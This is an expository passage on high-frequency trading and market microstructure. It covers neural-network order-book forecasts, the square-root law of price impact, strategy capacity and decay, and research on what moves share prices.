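A better forecast has to use patterns that a simple sum misses. Sirignano and Cont (2018), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, trained neural networks on the order books of NASDAQ stocks from January 2014 to May 2015. The networks predicted whether a stock's *mid-price*, halfway between the best buying and selling prices, would next move up or down. The mid-price changed every 1.7 seconds on average. Most networks trained on a single stock were right 5 to 10 percentage points more often than a linear model of the same stock.

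Sirignano and Cont then trained one network on all the stocks together, and it consistently beat the separate networks. They also left 25 stocks out of the training data, and on every one of them the shared network was more accurate than a network trained on that stock's own past, by 1.45 percentage points on average. Adding the 25 stocks to the training data improved its accuracy by only another 0.15 points. In another test, on about 500 new stocks, a shared network was about as accurate 18 months after its training data ended as it had been at the start.

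The shared network had far more data to learn from, since a year of trading in 500 stocks provides as much data as 500 years of trading in one. But each forecast used only the order book of the stock being forecast. The network could not have learned anything about a company that wasn't in its training data, so it must have learned how orders generally move prices. Sorting the stocks by industry before training didn't help.

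More information of the same kind did help. Networks that used the previous 5,000 price changes, about two hours of trading, were more accurate than those that used the last 100. Sirignano and Cont did not test whether anyone could make money from the forecasts.

Researchers have since built *foundation models* of order flow, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They are like language models, but they learn to predict the next order instead of the next word. *LOBERT* (Linna, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2025) turns each message to the exchange into a single token, the unit that such a model reads. *TradeFM* (2026) uses billions of US share transactions, and its model needs only the events that any participant can see, not the full order book. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses data from only one stock, that of Google's parent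 company.

Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, trained models on orders from computer simulations. Acero had chosen the simulations' hidden settings, and could therefore confirm that the models inferred them from the orders. After further training on real NASDAQ messages, the models were tested on stocks left out of training, where they predicted the next message better than models that had not started with the simulations. The simulated orders involved no companies, so the improvement can't have come from knowledge of any business. However, predicting the next message is a different task from predicting a price, and is worth nothing to a trader by itself.

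Shabashev went further and adapted such a model to forecast prices. The 300-million-parameter model first learned to predict orders in 73 markets on two cryptocurrency exchanges, using about two weeks of data from September and October 2026. It receives five facts about each order: whether it is a new order or a cancellation, whether it is to buy or to sell, its distance from the current price, its size, and the time since the previous event. None of these identifies the asset. Shabashev then trained the model to forecast the microprice of bitcoin.

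| Time ahead | Best order-book imbalance | Statistical model with hand-picked inputs | Adapted foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1 second | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 5 seconds | 0.21 | not tested | 0.24 |
| 30 seconds | 0.13 | not tested | −0.09 |

The figures are correlations between the forecast and the actual price change. The foundation model was the best up to one second ahead, and it remained the best in four tests over the next twelve days without retraining. At five seconds, any advantage over the simple imbalance could have been due to chance, and by 30 seconds the model had no predictive skill.

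The model also worked on two other cryptocurrencies, ether and solana, although Shabashev had adapted it only to bitcoin. Its correlations up to one second ahead were 0.26 to 0.33 for ether, compared with at most 0.14 for imbalance, and 0.13 to 0.32 for solana, compared with at most 0.05. The first stage of training included orders for both, so this is a weaker test than Sirignano and Cont's test on completely new stocks.

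A correlation of 0.44 is much higher than the 0.12 between car counts and retailers' share prices. But a retailer's shares can move by several per cent when it reports results, while the best prices for bitcoin didn't change in 73% of the fifth-of-a-second windows. When the mid-price did move, the model predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time. The moves it predicted were still smaller than the spread plus fees, so a trader who bought and sold on each forecast would lose money.

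The forecasts are useful to someone who is going to trade anyway. A market maker can withdraw an offer when the price is about to rise, and a fund that has already decided to buy can do so without waiting. But they have to act quickly. If the window starts one forecast length late, for example 0.2 seconds late for a forecast of the next 0.2 seconds, the correlation falls by 60 to 80%. Sending an order to a cryptocurrency exchange can take more than 0.1 seconds, so a slow connection would make the forecast much less useful.

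The short horizon also makes look-ahead easy to miss. Shabashev found that adding up the recorded gaps between orders to get each order's time would have caused an error of about 2.25 seconds. The model would then have appeared to predict price changes that overlapped with orders already in its input. An error that small wouldn't matter to a trader who holds shares for a month.

### Whether other stocks' orders help

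Sirignano and Cont trained their network on many stocks but made each forecast from a single stock's order book. Whether orders for other stocks would improve the forecast is a separate question, but they plausibly could. For example, an investor who wants to buy shares in all the large banks may start with one, and traders who notice could expect purchases of the others.

Cont, Cucuringu and Zhang (2021), in *Cross-Impact of Order Flow Imbalance in Equity Markets*, tested this on American shares. They first tried to explain each stock's price changes from order flow in the same minute. Their measure combined the imbalance at several price levels of the stock's own book, and it explained price changes better than the usual measure, which uses only the best prices. Adding other stocks' order flow then explained nothing more, because it only repeated information already in the stock's own book,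 like the second wire in the gambling example that copied the first.

Other stocks' recent order flow did, however, improve forecasts of a stock's return over the next minute. The improvement faded within minutes, and Cont, Cucuringu and Zhang did not deduct trading costs, so it may have been too small to profit from.

Both results make sense if information reaches some order books before others. After a full minute, a stock's own book already reflects that information, so other stocks' books add little. Before then, a trader who watches several books can anticipate a change. This is an advantage of wider information, but all of that information comes from exchanges.

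### What these traders watch and what they can ignore

High-frequency traders need data from more than one order book. Aquilina and colleagues list many prices that can set off a race to trade. In the United States, the same share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and a price move on one can make quotes on all the others out of date. Option prices depend on the price of the underlying share, and prices of bonds with similar maturities move together. A firm that quotes shares in London may have to watch index futures in Chicago.

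*Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (2019), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, finds a positive but short-lived relation between order flow in American shares and order flow in futures and other contracts based on them. Orders in one market played an important part in setting prices in the other, particularly in volatile periods.

Some firms also subscribe to machine-readable news feeds, which deliver a figure, such as the number of new jobs, without surrounding text. Before a scheduled announcement, a firm can program in the expected figure and the likely direction of the price move. A firm that waits for futures prices to react needs neither, but it reaches the quote later.

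A high-frequency trader needs to know some facts about each company. If a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight, and a program without a record of the split may treat the drop as a crash. A dividend also lowers the price by a predictable amount. On the day a company reports its results, a market maker may want a wider spread. Trading firms can buy a calendar that lists all of these events.

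A high-frequency trader does not need to know what a company sells, how much it earns, who runs it or whether its shares are overpriced. These things determine what the shares will be worth in a year, but they hardly affect how the price changes in the next second unless someone is trading on them. A market maker who expects to hold a share for a few seconds can quote it equally well whether the company is about to thrive or fail, as long as the orders give enough warning.

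High-frequency trading firms need broad knowledge to build a trading system, even though the system makes each decision from a small amount of data. Their engineers have to understand radio links, computer hardware and the detailed rules and fees of every exchange they use. Someone also has to work out which prices move together and notice when that relationship changes.

The system also depends on other traders who do follow the outside world. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, a market maker could learn the share's value from about 150 orders only because one trader in ten already knew it. If none did, purchases and sales would be balanced whatever the share was worth, so no amount of order data would reveal its value.

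## How much money an edge can absorb

The average latency race on the London Stock Exchange is worth about £2, and the winner couldn't make more by using more money, because the out-of-date quote covers a limited number of shares. Slower traders can buy far more, but their own orders push the price against them. *Capacity* is the amount of money a strategy can use before this market impact eliminates its edge. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) defines it more precisely as the level of investment at which profit in dollars is highest. Fees and spreads alone wouldn't create such a maximum, because they grow in proportion to the amount traded. Market impact does, because a larger order gets a worse price on every dollar.

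### The square-root law

Large investors usually split a big order into many small ones and send them over minutes or hours. Researchers call the whole series a *metaorder*. On average, it moves the price by roughly

$$\text{impact} \approx \text{daily volatility} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{order size}}{\text{daily volume}}},$$

where daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price movement. Suppose a share typically moves 2% in a day and traders exchange $1 billion of it. Buying $10 million then raises the price by about 2% × √0.01, or 20 basis points. Buying four times as much raises it by 40 basis points. In Kyle's model, where impact is proportional to order size, it would rise by 80.

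One explanation is that few people will sell close to the current price, but more become willing as the price rises. If the number of shares available at each price grows in proportion to the distance from the current price, a trader has to buy four times as many shares to move the price twice as far. Most of these potential sellers haven't posted an offer yet, so the order book doesn't show them.

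This explanation is one of many, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) says there is no consensus on which is right. Another theory, due to Bonart, starts from the fact that a randomly wandering price typically ends up at a distance from its starting point proportional to the square root of the number of trades. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this gives the size of the movement but not its direction, because the average movement of a random walk is zero. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed possible causes one at a time and found that the law broke down only without order splitting or without new offers to replace those that buyers had used up.

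The evidence for the law itself is much better. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow individual trading accounts. They treated an unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, by one trader in one stock on one day as a metaorder. They then measured the exponent $\delta$ in

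$$\text{impact} \propto (\text{order size})^{\delta},$$

which the square-root law says is 0.5. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa also simulated prices for which the exponent was exactly 0.5, and measured them in the same way. They got an average of 0.489 again, and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the apparent differences between stocks were measurement error. The average for 1,293 active traders was 0.493, which suggests that the law holds for very different trading strategies.

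Earlier studies mostly used the private records of particular brokers or funds. Sato and Kanazawa list results for shares, futures, options and bitcoin with exponents from 0.4 to 0.7, mostly close to 0.5. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), Vasaikar found that a square root fitted the data for Apple's shares much better than a straight line or a logarithm. Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous orders belonged together, so this is weaker evidence than the Tokyo study.

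The law does not cover every trade. For small orders, impact is closer to proportional to size, and *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives a gradual change between the two patterns as a trader buys faster. Sato and Kanazawa left out metaorders that took less than a minute and days when the exchange's price limits or emergency halts applied, so their results are of little use for understanding high-frequency trading or crashes. They also ended every metaorder at the close of the day, whereas a large fund may buy for weeks. The law also describes an average, and when a fund buys after good news, the price will often rise for reasons unrelated to its order.

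### From the size of an edge to the size of an order

Let $e$ be the edge per dollar before impact, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $V$ the daily volume and $Q$ the size of the order. If the cost per dollar traded follows the square-root law, then

$$\text{profit} = Q\left(e - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}\right).$$

The total cost of impact grows as $Q^{3/2}$, the form that *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) also uses. Profit is highest when the impact equals two-thirds of the edge, which gives

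$$Q^* = \frac{4}{9}\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)^2 V, \qquad \text{profit}^* = \frac{4}{27}\,\frac{e^3}{\sigma^2}\,V.$$

The best order therefore grows with the square of the edge, and the profit with its cube. An order 2.25 times the best size makes nothing at all. For a share with $1 billion of daily volume and 2% volatility, the figures are:

| Edge | Best order | Profit per trade | Trades needed to earn $1 million |
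|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bp | $280,000 | $46 | 21,600 |
| 10 bp | $1.1 million | $370 | 2,700 |
| 20 bp | $4.4 million | $2,960 | 338 |
| 40 bp | $17.8 million | $23,700 | 42 |

The 40 bp edge is four times as large as the 10 bp edge but earns 64 times as much per trade, assuming an exponent of 0.5. It would earn about 29 times as much if the true exponent were 0.7, and about 128 times as much if it were 0.4.

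The dollar amounts are only rough. Someone who buys gradually pays less than the full impact on the early purchases, but must usually pay again to sell. If each side costs two-thirds of the full impact, the best order for the 10 bp edge falls to about $625,000 and the profit to about $210. In the table above, I have in effect set the law's multiplier to one, but Vasaikar's estimate for Apple was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. A multiplier of 0.34 would make both the best order and the profit nearly nine times as large.

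Spreads and fees take a larger share of the profit from small edges than from large ones. If they cost 5 bp per trade, the 10 bp edge shrinks to 5 bp and its profit falls from $370 to $46. The 40 bp edge shrinks to 35 bp and still earns about $15,900, 343 times as much as the smaller edge.

### Small edges that recur

A small edge can earn more in total than a large one if it appears often enough. Suppose a pattern in the order book offers a 10 bp edge 20 times a day, and news about the company offers a 40 bp edge once a week. Over a year of 250 trading days, trading the pattern earns about $1.85 million and trading the news earns about $1.23 million. Trading the pattern also requires only $1.1 million at a time, so it returns about 170% a year on that money, compared with 7% for trading the news.

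This comparison assumes that the 20 daily trades don't interfere with each other. The price tends to drift back after a metaorder ends, and purchases may alternate with sales. But if all 20 trades were purchases in quick succession, they would act like a single $22 million order, with an impact of about 30 bp, three times the edge.

A trader with plenty of money has a reason to hold positions for longer. Price moves grow roughly with the square root of time, so an equally accurate forecast gives a larger edge over a longer period. An American trading day has 390 minutes, so a one-day forecast gives about 20 times the edge of a one-minute forecast, and the most profitable order earns about 7,700 times as much. But the one-minute forecast is available 390 times as often, so the daily forecast earns about 20 times as much overall.

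Forecasts are rarely equally accurate at both horizons. The bitcoin model described earlier had no skill left after 30 seconds. By the same calculation, though, a daily forecast needs only about 37% of the one-minute forecast's correlation with price changes to earn as much.

### A fund that stays small

The total profit available in a niche is also limited. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage in shares is worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. That would make a single firm that won every race extremely profitable, but it would add only 0.5% a year to a $1 trillion portfolio, before the cost of the equipment.

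Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, runs funds on both sides of this trade-off. Its Medallion fund looks for many small, short-lived patterns in prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money. Renaissance has kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out profits, though the fund borrows heavily and so trades with much more. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Paying out the profits makes sense if the patterns can't absorb that much.

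In 2005 Renaissance opened a fund for outsiders and told them its strategy might handle $100 billion. The fund held shares for a month or more and also used companies' financial statements, so it combined a longer horizon with wider information. Its results have been far more ordinary than Medallion's. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the larger fund lost about a fifth of its value. The same firm's skill and computers evidently did not produce the same edge at a larger scale, though one bad year is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

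### Trading firms move to longer horizons

High-frequency firms have been expanding in the same direction. Sen (Reuters, April 2026) reports 2025 trading revenue for Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, two of the largest American trading firms. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) covers a third, and Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* covers a British rival. The main source for holding periods is IFR's *Trading titans diverge, as Jane Street’s prop push pays off* (2025).

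| Firm | Revenue, 2025 | How long it holds positions |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | Often minutes or hours; weeks or months in one unit |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | Five minutes on average; a quarter of positions overnight |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | Milliseconds to seconds in its core business |
| XTX Markets | £3.9 billion | Not reported |

The three American firms' combined revenue was about 13 times the estimate for all latency arbitrage in shares, so most of it must have come from other kinds of trading. Hudson River started as a high-frequency firm, but Bloomberg Law's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025) reports that it increasingly holds positions for days and even weeks. Its revenue was $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*.

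The same shift appears across the industry. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports that trading firms' revenue from market making rose by 20% in 2025, to $30.2 billion. Revenue from trading and investing their own capital rose by almost 60%, to $84.3 billion. Some of this growth came from unusually volatile markets and gains on Jane Street's stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, rather than from skill.

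Holding positions for longer also brings larger losses. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026 after investments linked to AI shares and to a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, fell sharply. A market maker that holds a share for a few seconds has little exposure to such a fall. Even so, the firm's net trading revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $40 billion, according to Finance Magnates' *From Jane Street's $40 Billion to the $193 Futures Evaluation*.

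These firms are spending heavily on computers for forecasting as well as for speed. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Hudson River signed a multibillion-dollar deal in August 2026 with CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Jane Street had already agreed to spend $6 billion on CoreWeave's capacity. According to a Chinese report on the deals, *CoreWeave(CRWV.US)再获金融巨头订单* (金融界, 2026), more computing power lets such firms make larger trades over longer horizons. Kevin Lee, Hudson River's head of research and development, gave the simpler reason that researchers can try more ideas.

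XTX Markets has scaled differently, by spreading small edges across a huge number of markets. It says it forecasts the prices of more than 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments, and trades over $250 billion a day. Its 2025 revenue works out at roughly 0.8 basis points per dollar traded, at about $1.30 to the pound. It has about 250 employees and is building a data center in Finland with 22.5 megawatts of computing power to run its forecasting models.

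### Adding teams instead of enlarging trades

Multi-manager hedge funds such as Millennium and Citadel increase capacity by hiring more specialists. One team might trade only bank shares, while another trades natural gas. In 2025 Millennium managed roughly $80 billion through more than 300 teams.

Each team gets a share of the fund's capital and strict limits on risk. It usually has to balance purchases with short sales, so that its result depends on which securities it picks and not on whether the market rises. The central office watches for risks that many teams share and moves capital away from teams that lose money. Millennium reportedly halves a team's capital after a loss of 5% and closes the team after 7.5%.

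The square-root law explains why this works better than giving all the money to the best team. If a team already trades at its most profitable size, doubling its orders lowers its profit. Adding a second team with an equally good edge in different shares doubles the total profit. It also reduces risk relative to profit, if the teams' results are largely independent. By Grinold's rule, 100 independent teams, each with an information ratio of 0.5, would have a combined ratio of 5. If the correlation between any two teams' results were 0.05, the combined ratio would be only about 2, which is why the central office works so hard to remove shared risks.

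Teams can also raise each other's trading costs. Two teams that each buy $5 million of the same share have in effect placed one $10 million order, and their combined impact costs are about 41% higher than if they had traded in separate markets. If one buys while the other sells, the fund can match the two orders internally and avoid most of the cost.

This width is expensive, because investors typically pay for the teams' salaries, data and technology on top of a share of the profits. It also has limits. Citadel returned about $7 billion of profits to its investors at the end of 2023, and Millennium has placed billions of dollars with outside managers. A multi-manager fund as a whole follows a very wide range of facts, but its natural gas team doesn't need to understand banks.

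### How an edge decays

Capacity shrinks when other traders find the same signal, because their orders add to the price impact. Suppose ten firms discover the 40 bp edge in the earlier example, and each chooses its most profitable order size knowing that the others will trade too. Together they buy about twice as much as a single firm would, but they earn a total of only about $6,900, or $690 each, compared with $23,700 for a single firm trading alone.

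McLean and Pontiff measured this kind of decay in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They examined 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict American share returns. Compared with the years each original study covered, returns from trading on the characteristics were 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1% a month during the study would therefore earn 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% after it.

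Few traders could have learned of a result before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much the original studies exaggerated returns by picking out patterns that arose by chance. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, returns fell less in shares that were risky or expensive to trade.

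If a 58% fall in returns reduces a large trader's edge on each trade by the same percentage, the best order shrinks by 82% and the profit falls by 93%.

Later research mostly agrees that chance explains only part of the decline. Chen and Zimmermann, in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), estimated that selecting lucky results accounts for only about 12% of the returns in the original studies. Trading costs reduce returns further. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023), examined 204 published patterns and found that the average one had an expected return of about 4 basis points a month after spreads and decay.

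Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, studied 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in the patterns' returns after publication only in the United States. Limited capacity in smaller markets may be part of the reason. With the same edge and volatility, a market with a hundredth of the trading volume offers a hundredth of the profit, which may not cover the cost of research and of setting up to trade there. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the 39 markets include large ones such as Japan's.

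## Studying companies or studying other traders

A trading firm that doubles its computing power can use the extra power to learn more about companies or more about other traders. If it learns that a retailer's sales have risen, it can better predict what the shares will be worth. If it learns that a pension fund is selling shares to pay pensions, it has reason to think that the price has fallen only temporarily, though it has learned nothing about the companies. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2020), in *Long-Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, modeled how investors choose between these two kinds of knowledge as their technology improves.

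### A model of the choice

Investors in the model can process company data, which helps them forecast dividends, or *demand data*, which helps them estimate how much uninformed traders are buying or selling. Demand data includes price trends, customer orders that a broker passes on, and tweets that show investors' mood. For example, *The Long-Run Evolution of the Financial Sector* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2016) quotes a report that the broker ETrade was sending about 40% of its customers' trades to the trading firm Citadel.

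There is one share, which pays a dividend every period:

1. A new generation of investors divides its limited processing power between company data and demand data.
2. Uninformed traders sell $x$ shares, or buy if $x$ is negative.
3. The investors look at their data and at the price, and decide how many shares to hold. The price settles where they are willing to hold all of them.
4. The company pays its dividend. The investors sell their shares to the next generation, which has more processing power.

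If $y$ is the part of the dividend that past dividends don't predict, the price is

$$\text{price} = \text{terms everyone knows} + C\,y - |D|\,x.$$

$C$ measures how strongly the price reflects what investors have learned about the dividend, and $|D|$ measures how far uninformed selling pushes the price down. Someone who sees only a high price can't tell whether it comes from a high $y$ or a low $x$. Suppose the price rises by a dollar, and an investor learns from demand data that uninformed buying caused 80 cents of the rise. Only 20 cents then reflects what other investors know, and most of the rise will probably reverse. Demand data therefore helps an investor trade against uninformed traders and work out what informed traders know.

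Let $\Omega_f$ be the precision of an investor's data about the dividend, and $\Omega_x$ the precision of the data about uninformed orders. Processing power $K$ limits them:

$$\Omega_f^2 + \chi\,\Omega_x^2 \le K,$$

where $\chi$ is higher if demand data is harder to process. The squares mean that each further gain in precision about the same thing costs more than the last. Investors want the largest possible value of $\Omega_f + (C/D)^2\,\Omega_x$, because demand data is useful only to the extent that the price contains something to extract. The best division is

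$$\frac{\Omega_x}{\Omega_f} = \frac{1}{\chi}\left(\frac{C}{D}\right)^2.$$

### From company data to demand data

When technology is poor, investors know almost nothing about the next dividend, so the price contains almost no information about it and $C$ is close to zero. Investors then use nearly all their processing power on company data, because looking for uninformed trades is of little use when almost every trade is uninformed.

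As technology improves, investors learn more about the company and trade on what they learn, which makes the price more informative and demand data more valuable. Company data is worth less to each investor as more of them use it, like research in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Demand data can have increasing returns, because investors who use it extract more information from the price and trade on that too, which makes the price more informative and demand data more valuable still.

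The effect is easiest to see in a simpler version of the model, in which the share pays a single dividend and investors can't resell it. If the two kinds of data are equally hard to process, solving the equations gives these figures, in arbitrary units:

| Processing power, as a share of the maximum | Precision of company data | Precision of demand data | Value of demand data relative to company data |
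|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 48 | 13 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 57 | 28 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

Between the last two rows, investors gain a quarter more processing power but learn less about the company than before.

With more processing power than the maximum, the simpler version has no equilibrium. Resale solves this problem by adding a risk that no data can remove. A buyer has to worry about the price that the next generation will pay, which depends on news that doesn't exist yet. The more data that generation has, the more strongly its price will respond to the news. The variance of what a buyer gets back is

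$$C_{\text{next}}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y) + D_{\text{next}}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \text{remaining uncertainty about this dividend},$$

and today's data can reduce only the last term. This risk stops $C/|D|$ from rising forever. Once the ratio levels off, the equation for the best division keeps the two kinds of data in fixed proportion, and both grow together. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that such an outcome exists if dividends are not too unpredictable.

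### How well the model fits

Farboodi and Veldkamp chose the model's parameters to match S&P 500 companies from 1985 to 2015, and assumed that the amount of data investors process grows by 20% a year, based on processor speeds and data-center workloads. In the simulation, demand data surges and soon makes up most of what investors process, while the amount of company data they process falls. Prices still become steadily more informative. By the end, nearly all the accuracy of investors' dividend forecasts comes from demand data, but this still requires a little company research, because without any, prices would contain no company information to extract.

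The evidence that real investors have made this shift is weak, and Farboodi and Veldkamp call it only suggestive. Since 2000, hedge funds that describe their strategy as "fundamental" have lost ground to quantitative and mixed funds. Between 2004 and 2016, Google searches for "order flow" roughly tripled, while searches for "fundamental analysis" fell by about half. But a quantitative fund may analyze company accounts, so its label doesn't show that it studies other traders. A study they cite provides better evidence. It found that between 1960 and 2010, share prices became 60% more informative about earnings three years ahead. That fits the model, but better company research alone could also explain it.

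The model leaves out much of what distinguishes real trading strategies. It has only one share, so investors can't specialize in an industry. It has no trading frequency, so demand data could mean a millisecond's warning or a month of tweets, and the model doesn't cover the effect of data on short and long horizons described earlier. All investors are identical, so each uses some of both kinds of data, whereas many real firms concentrate on one. The squares in the processing limit also encourage this mixture. If each extra unit of precision took the same processing capacity, an investor would put everything into whichever kind was worth more. Farboodi and Veldkamp report that the main forces also appear under most other standard limits, but the exact division of effort depends on the limit they chose.

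### What moves share prices

In the model, only uninformed orders and news about dividends move prices. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, estimated how much each contributes in practice, using daily returns on all common shares on the main American exchanges from 1960 to 2015. They assume that information changes a price permanently and that the effect of noise wears off. In their example, unexpected buying raises a price by 0.90% on the first day, and over the following days the price falls back to 0.45% above where it started, so half of the first day's rise was information and half was noise.

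They then attribute a lasting change to market-wide information if it follows the market's return, and to private information about the company if it follows unusual buying or selling of the share. They attribute any remaining changes to public information about the company.

| Source of daily price variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Public information about the company | 37% |
| Noise | 31% |
| Private information about the company | 24% |
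| Market-wide information | 8% |

Noise has fallen sharply since the mid-1990s and is lower for large companies. It matters more over shorter periods. Using earlier research, Brogaard and colleagues estimate that noise made up 82% of intraday price variance in 1989.

The division between public and private information is less certain than it appears in the table, because the method doesn't use news. If a company announces good results and investors rush to buy, the lasting rise may count as private information. Brogaard and colleagues therefore regard their private share as an upper limit. They also lacked a direct measure of buying and selling for the whole period, so they treated all of a day's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. This may overstate how closely trading is related to price changes. When they used a method that classifies individual trades, the private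 share was smaller, though they think that method underestimates it.

"Noise" is also a misleading name for some of what the paper measures. If a price takes a week to respond fully to good results, the delay counts as noise, although a trader who understood the results could profit from it. But the paper classifies a price change as permanent or temporary after 15 trading days, so a mistake that the market takes a year to correct can count as information.

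### Price jumps without news

Another way to find out what moves prices is to look for news around the largest moves. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), Cutler, Poterba and Summers had difficulty explaining more than a third of the variance in American stock market returns with economic news. Large moves often came on days when they could identify no major news.

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and colleagues at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm, repeated the exercise minute by minute in *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008). They counted a *jump* whenever a share moved in one minute by more than four times its average one-minute move over two hours. Each share had seven or eight jumps a day, but only one news item every three days. If price changes followed a bell curve, there would be about one jump every two days. The probability of a jump only doubled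 in the two minutes after a news item, so most news had little effect. When they also counted jumps across the market or a sector as news, these explained only 21% of the jumps in individual shares.

In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) studied price jumps in 300 shares from 2015 to 2020. They grouped jumps that came close together and removed movements that affected many shares at once. Of the remaining 106,680 groups, 1,073 (1%) began near a news item. Volatility rises suddenly after news and fades fairly quickly, whereas it builds for up to 75 minutes before a jump without news and fades more slowly afterwards. Views of YouTube videos follow similar patterns, depending on whether a video spreads by word of mouth or gets sudden publicity.

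If news doesn't cause most jumps, the most likely cause is a shortage of standing offers. Joulin and colleagues note that the order book for a share typically holds offers worth only a hundred-thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the company's value, or $1 million to $10 million for a company worth $100 billion. Market makers cancel offers at any sign of trouble to avoid adverse selection, and with fewer offers in the book, an ordinary order can move the price a long way. More market makers see that move as a further sign of trouble and withdraw too.

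### Objections to the jump counts

These counts cover only regular trading hours, so they miss most earnings announcements. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2026) studied after-hours trading in 50 American shares from 2008 to 2020. The probability of a price jump was over 90% on evenings with an earnings announcement, about 4% on other evenings and 3% in regular trading sessions. *Information, trading, and volatility* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues) found that news explained 49.6% of the company-specific volatility in share prices overnight, but only 12.4% during trading hours.

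The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a jump. Joulin and colleagues' count amounts to about 1,800 jumps per share a year, whereas a 3% chance per session implies only seven or eight sessions a year with a jump. Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2026) argue in *Fact or friction* that most apparent jumps are bursts of volatility, which look like single leaps only when researchers check prices too seldom. Their argument weakens the claim that jumps are common. But a burst of volatility without news still needs an explanation, which probably has more to do with traders than with the company.

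Researchers may also overlook the news that caused a jump. In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) found that only 4.3% of the jumps in their data came within three minutes of news, but about half had the sudden shape typical of an outside cause. For example, 248 shares jumped in a single minute on September 24, 2019, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. The method didn't count the announcement as news because it wasn't about any of the companies. Aubrun and colleagues think many other simultaneous jumps spread from one share to the next, with traders treating the first jump as news.

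Researchers can match more jumps to news when they collect more news. *Jumps, News, and Subsequent Return Dynamics* links 43% of the jumps in 205 American exchange-traded funds to economic announcements, but its data contains about ten announcements per trading day, so some of the matches must be coincidences. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* (Aït-Sahalia, Li and Li, 2024) covers news about companies, industries and the economy. It finds that most relevant news quickly causes a jump, but the vast majority of jumps have no public news to explain them.

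Some of those jumps could come from private information. Joulin and colleagues argue that a trader with valuable private information would hide it by trading gradually, like the insider in Kyle's model. They also found almost no connection between the largest trades and the largest price changes. Their first argument is weaker if several traders have the same information, because each then has a reason to trade before the others.

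News explains the largest movements much better. In *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), Bouchaud estimates that news would cause most jumps only among movements about 60 times the normal size, far larger than any in the data. But his estimate covers only one-minute movements during trading hours. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021), Baker, Bloom and colleagues read next-day newspaper reports of more than 8,000 large daily movements in 19 national stock markets, and found that the causes have become clearer over the past century. Journalists may offer a reason even when there isn't one, but that probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

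### What a trader needs to know about other traders

Knowing what causes price movements doesn't directly show where the profit is. Public information about companies accounts for the largest share of price movements in Brogaard and colleagues' breakdown, but everyone receives it at the same time. Christensen and colleagues tested a rule of buying after good earnings surprises and selling after bad ones. At quoted prices, the rule earned an average of 0.72% per trade over the whole period, but no reliable profit from 2016 to 2020. Traders can also profit from noise, because a price that has moved without good reason tends to come back, but they have to recognize the movement as noise before it does.

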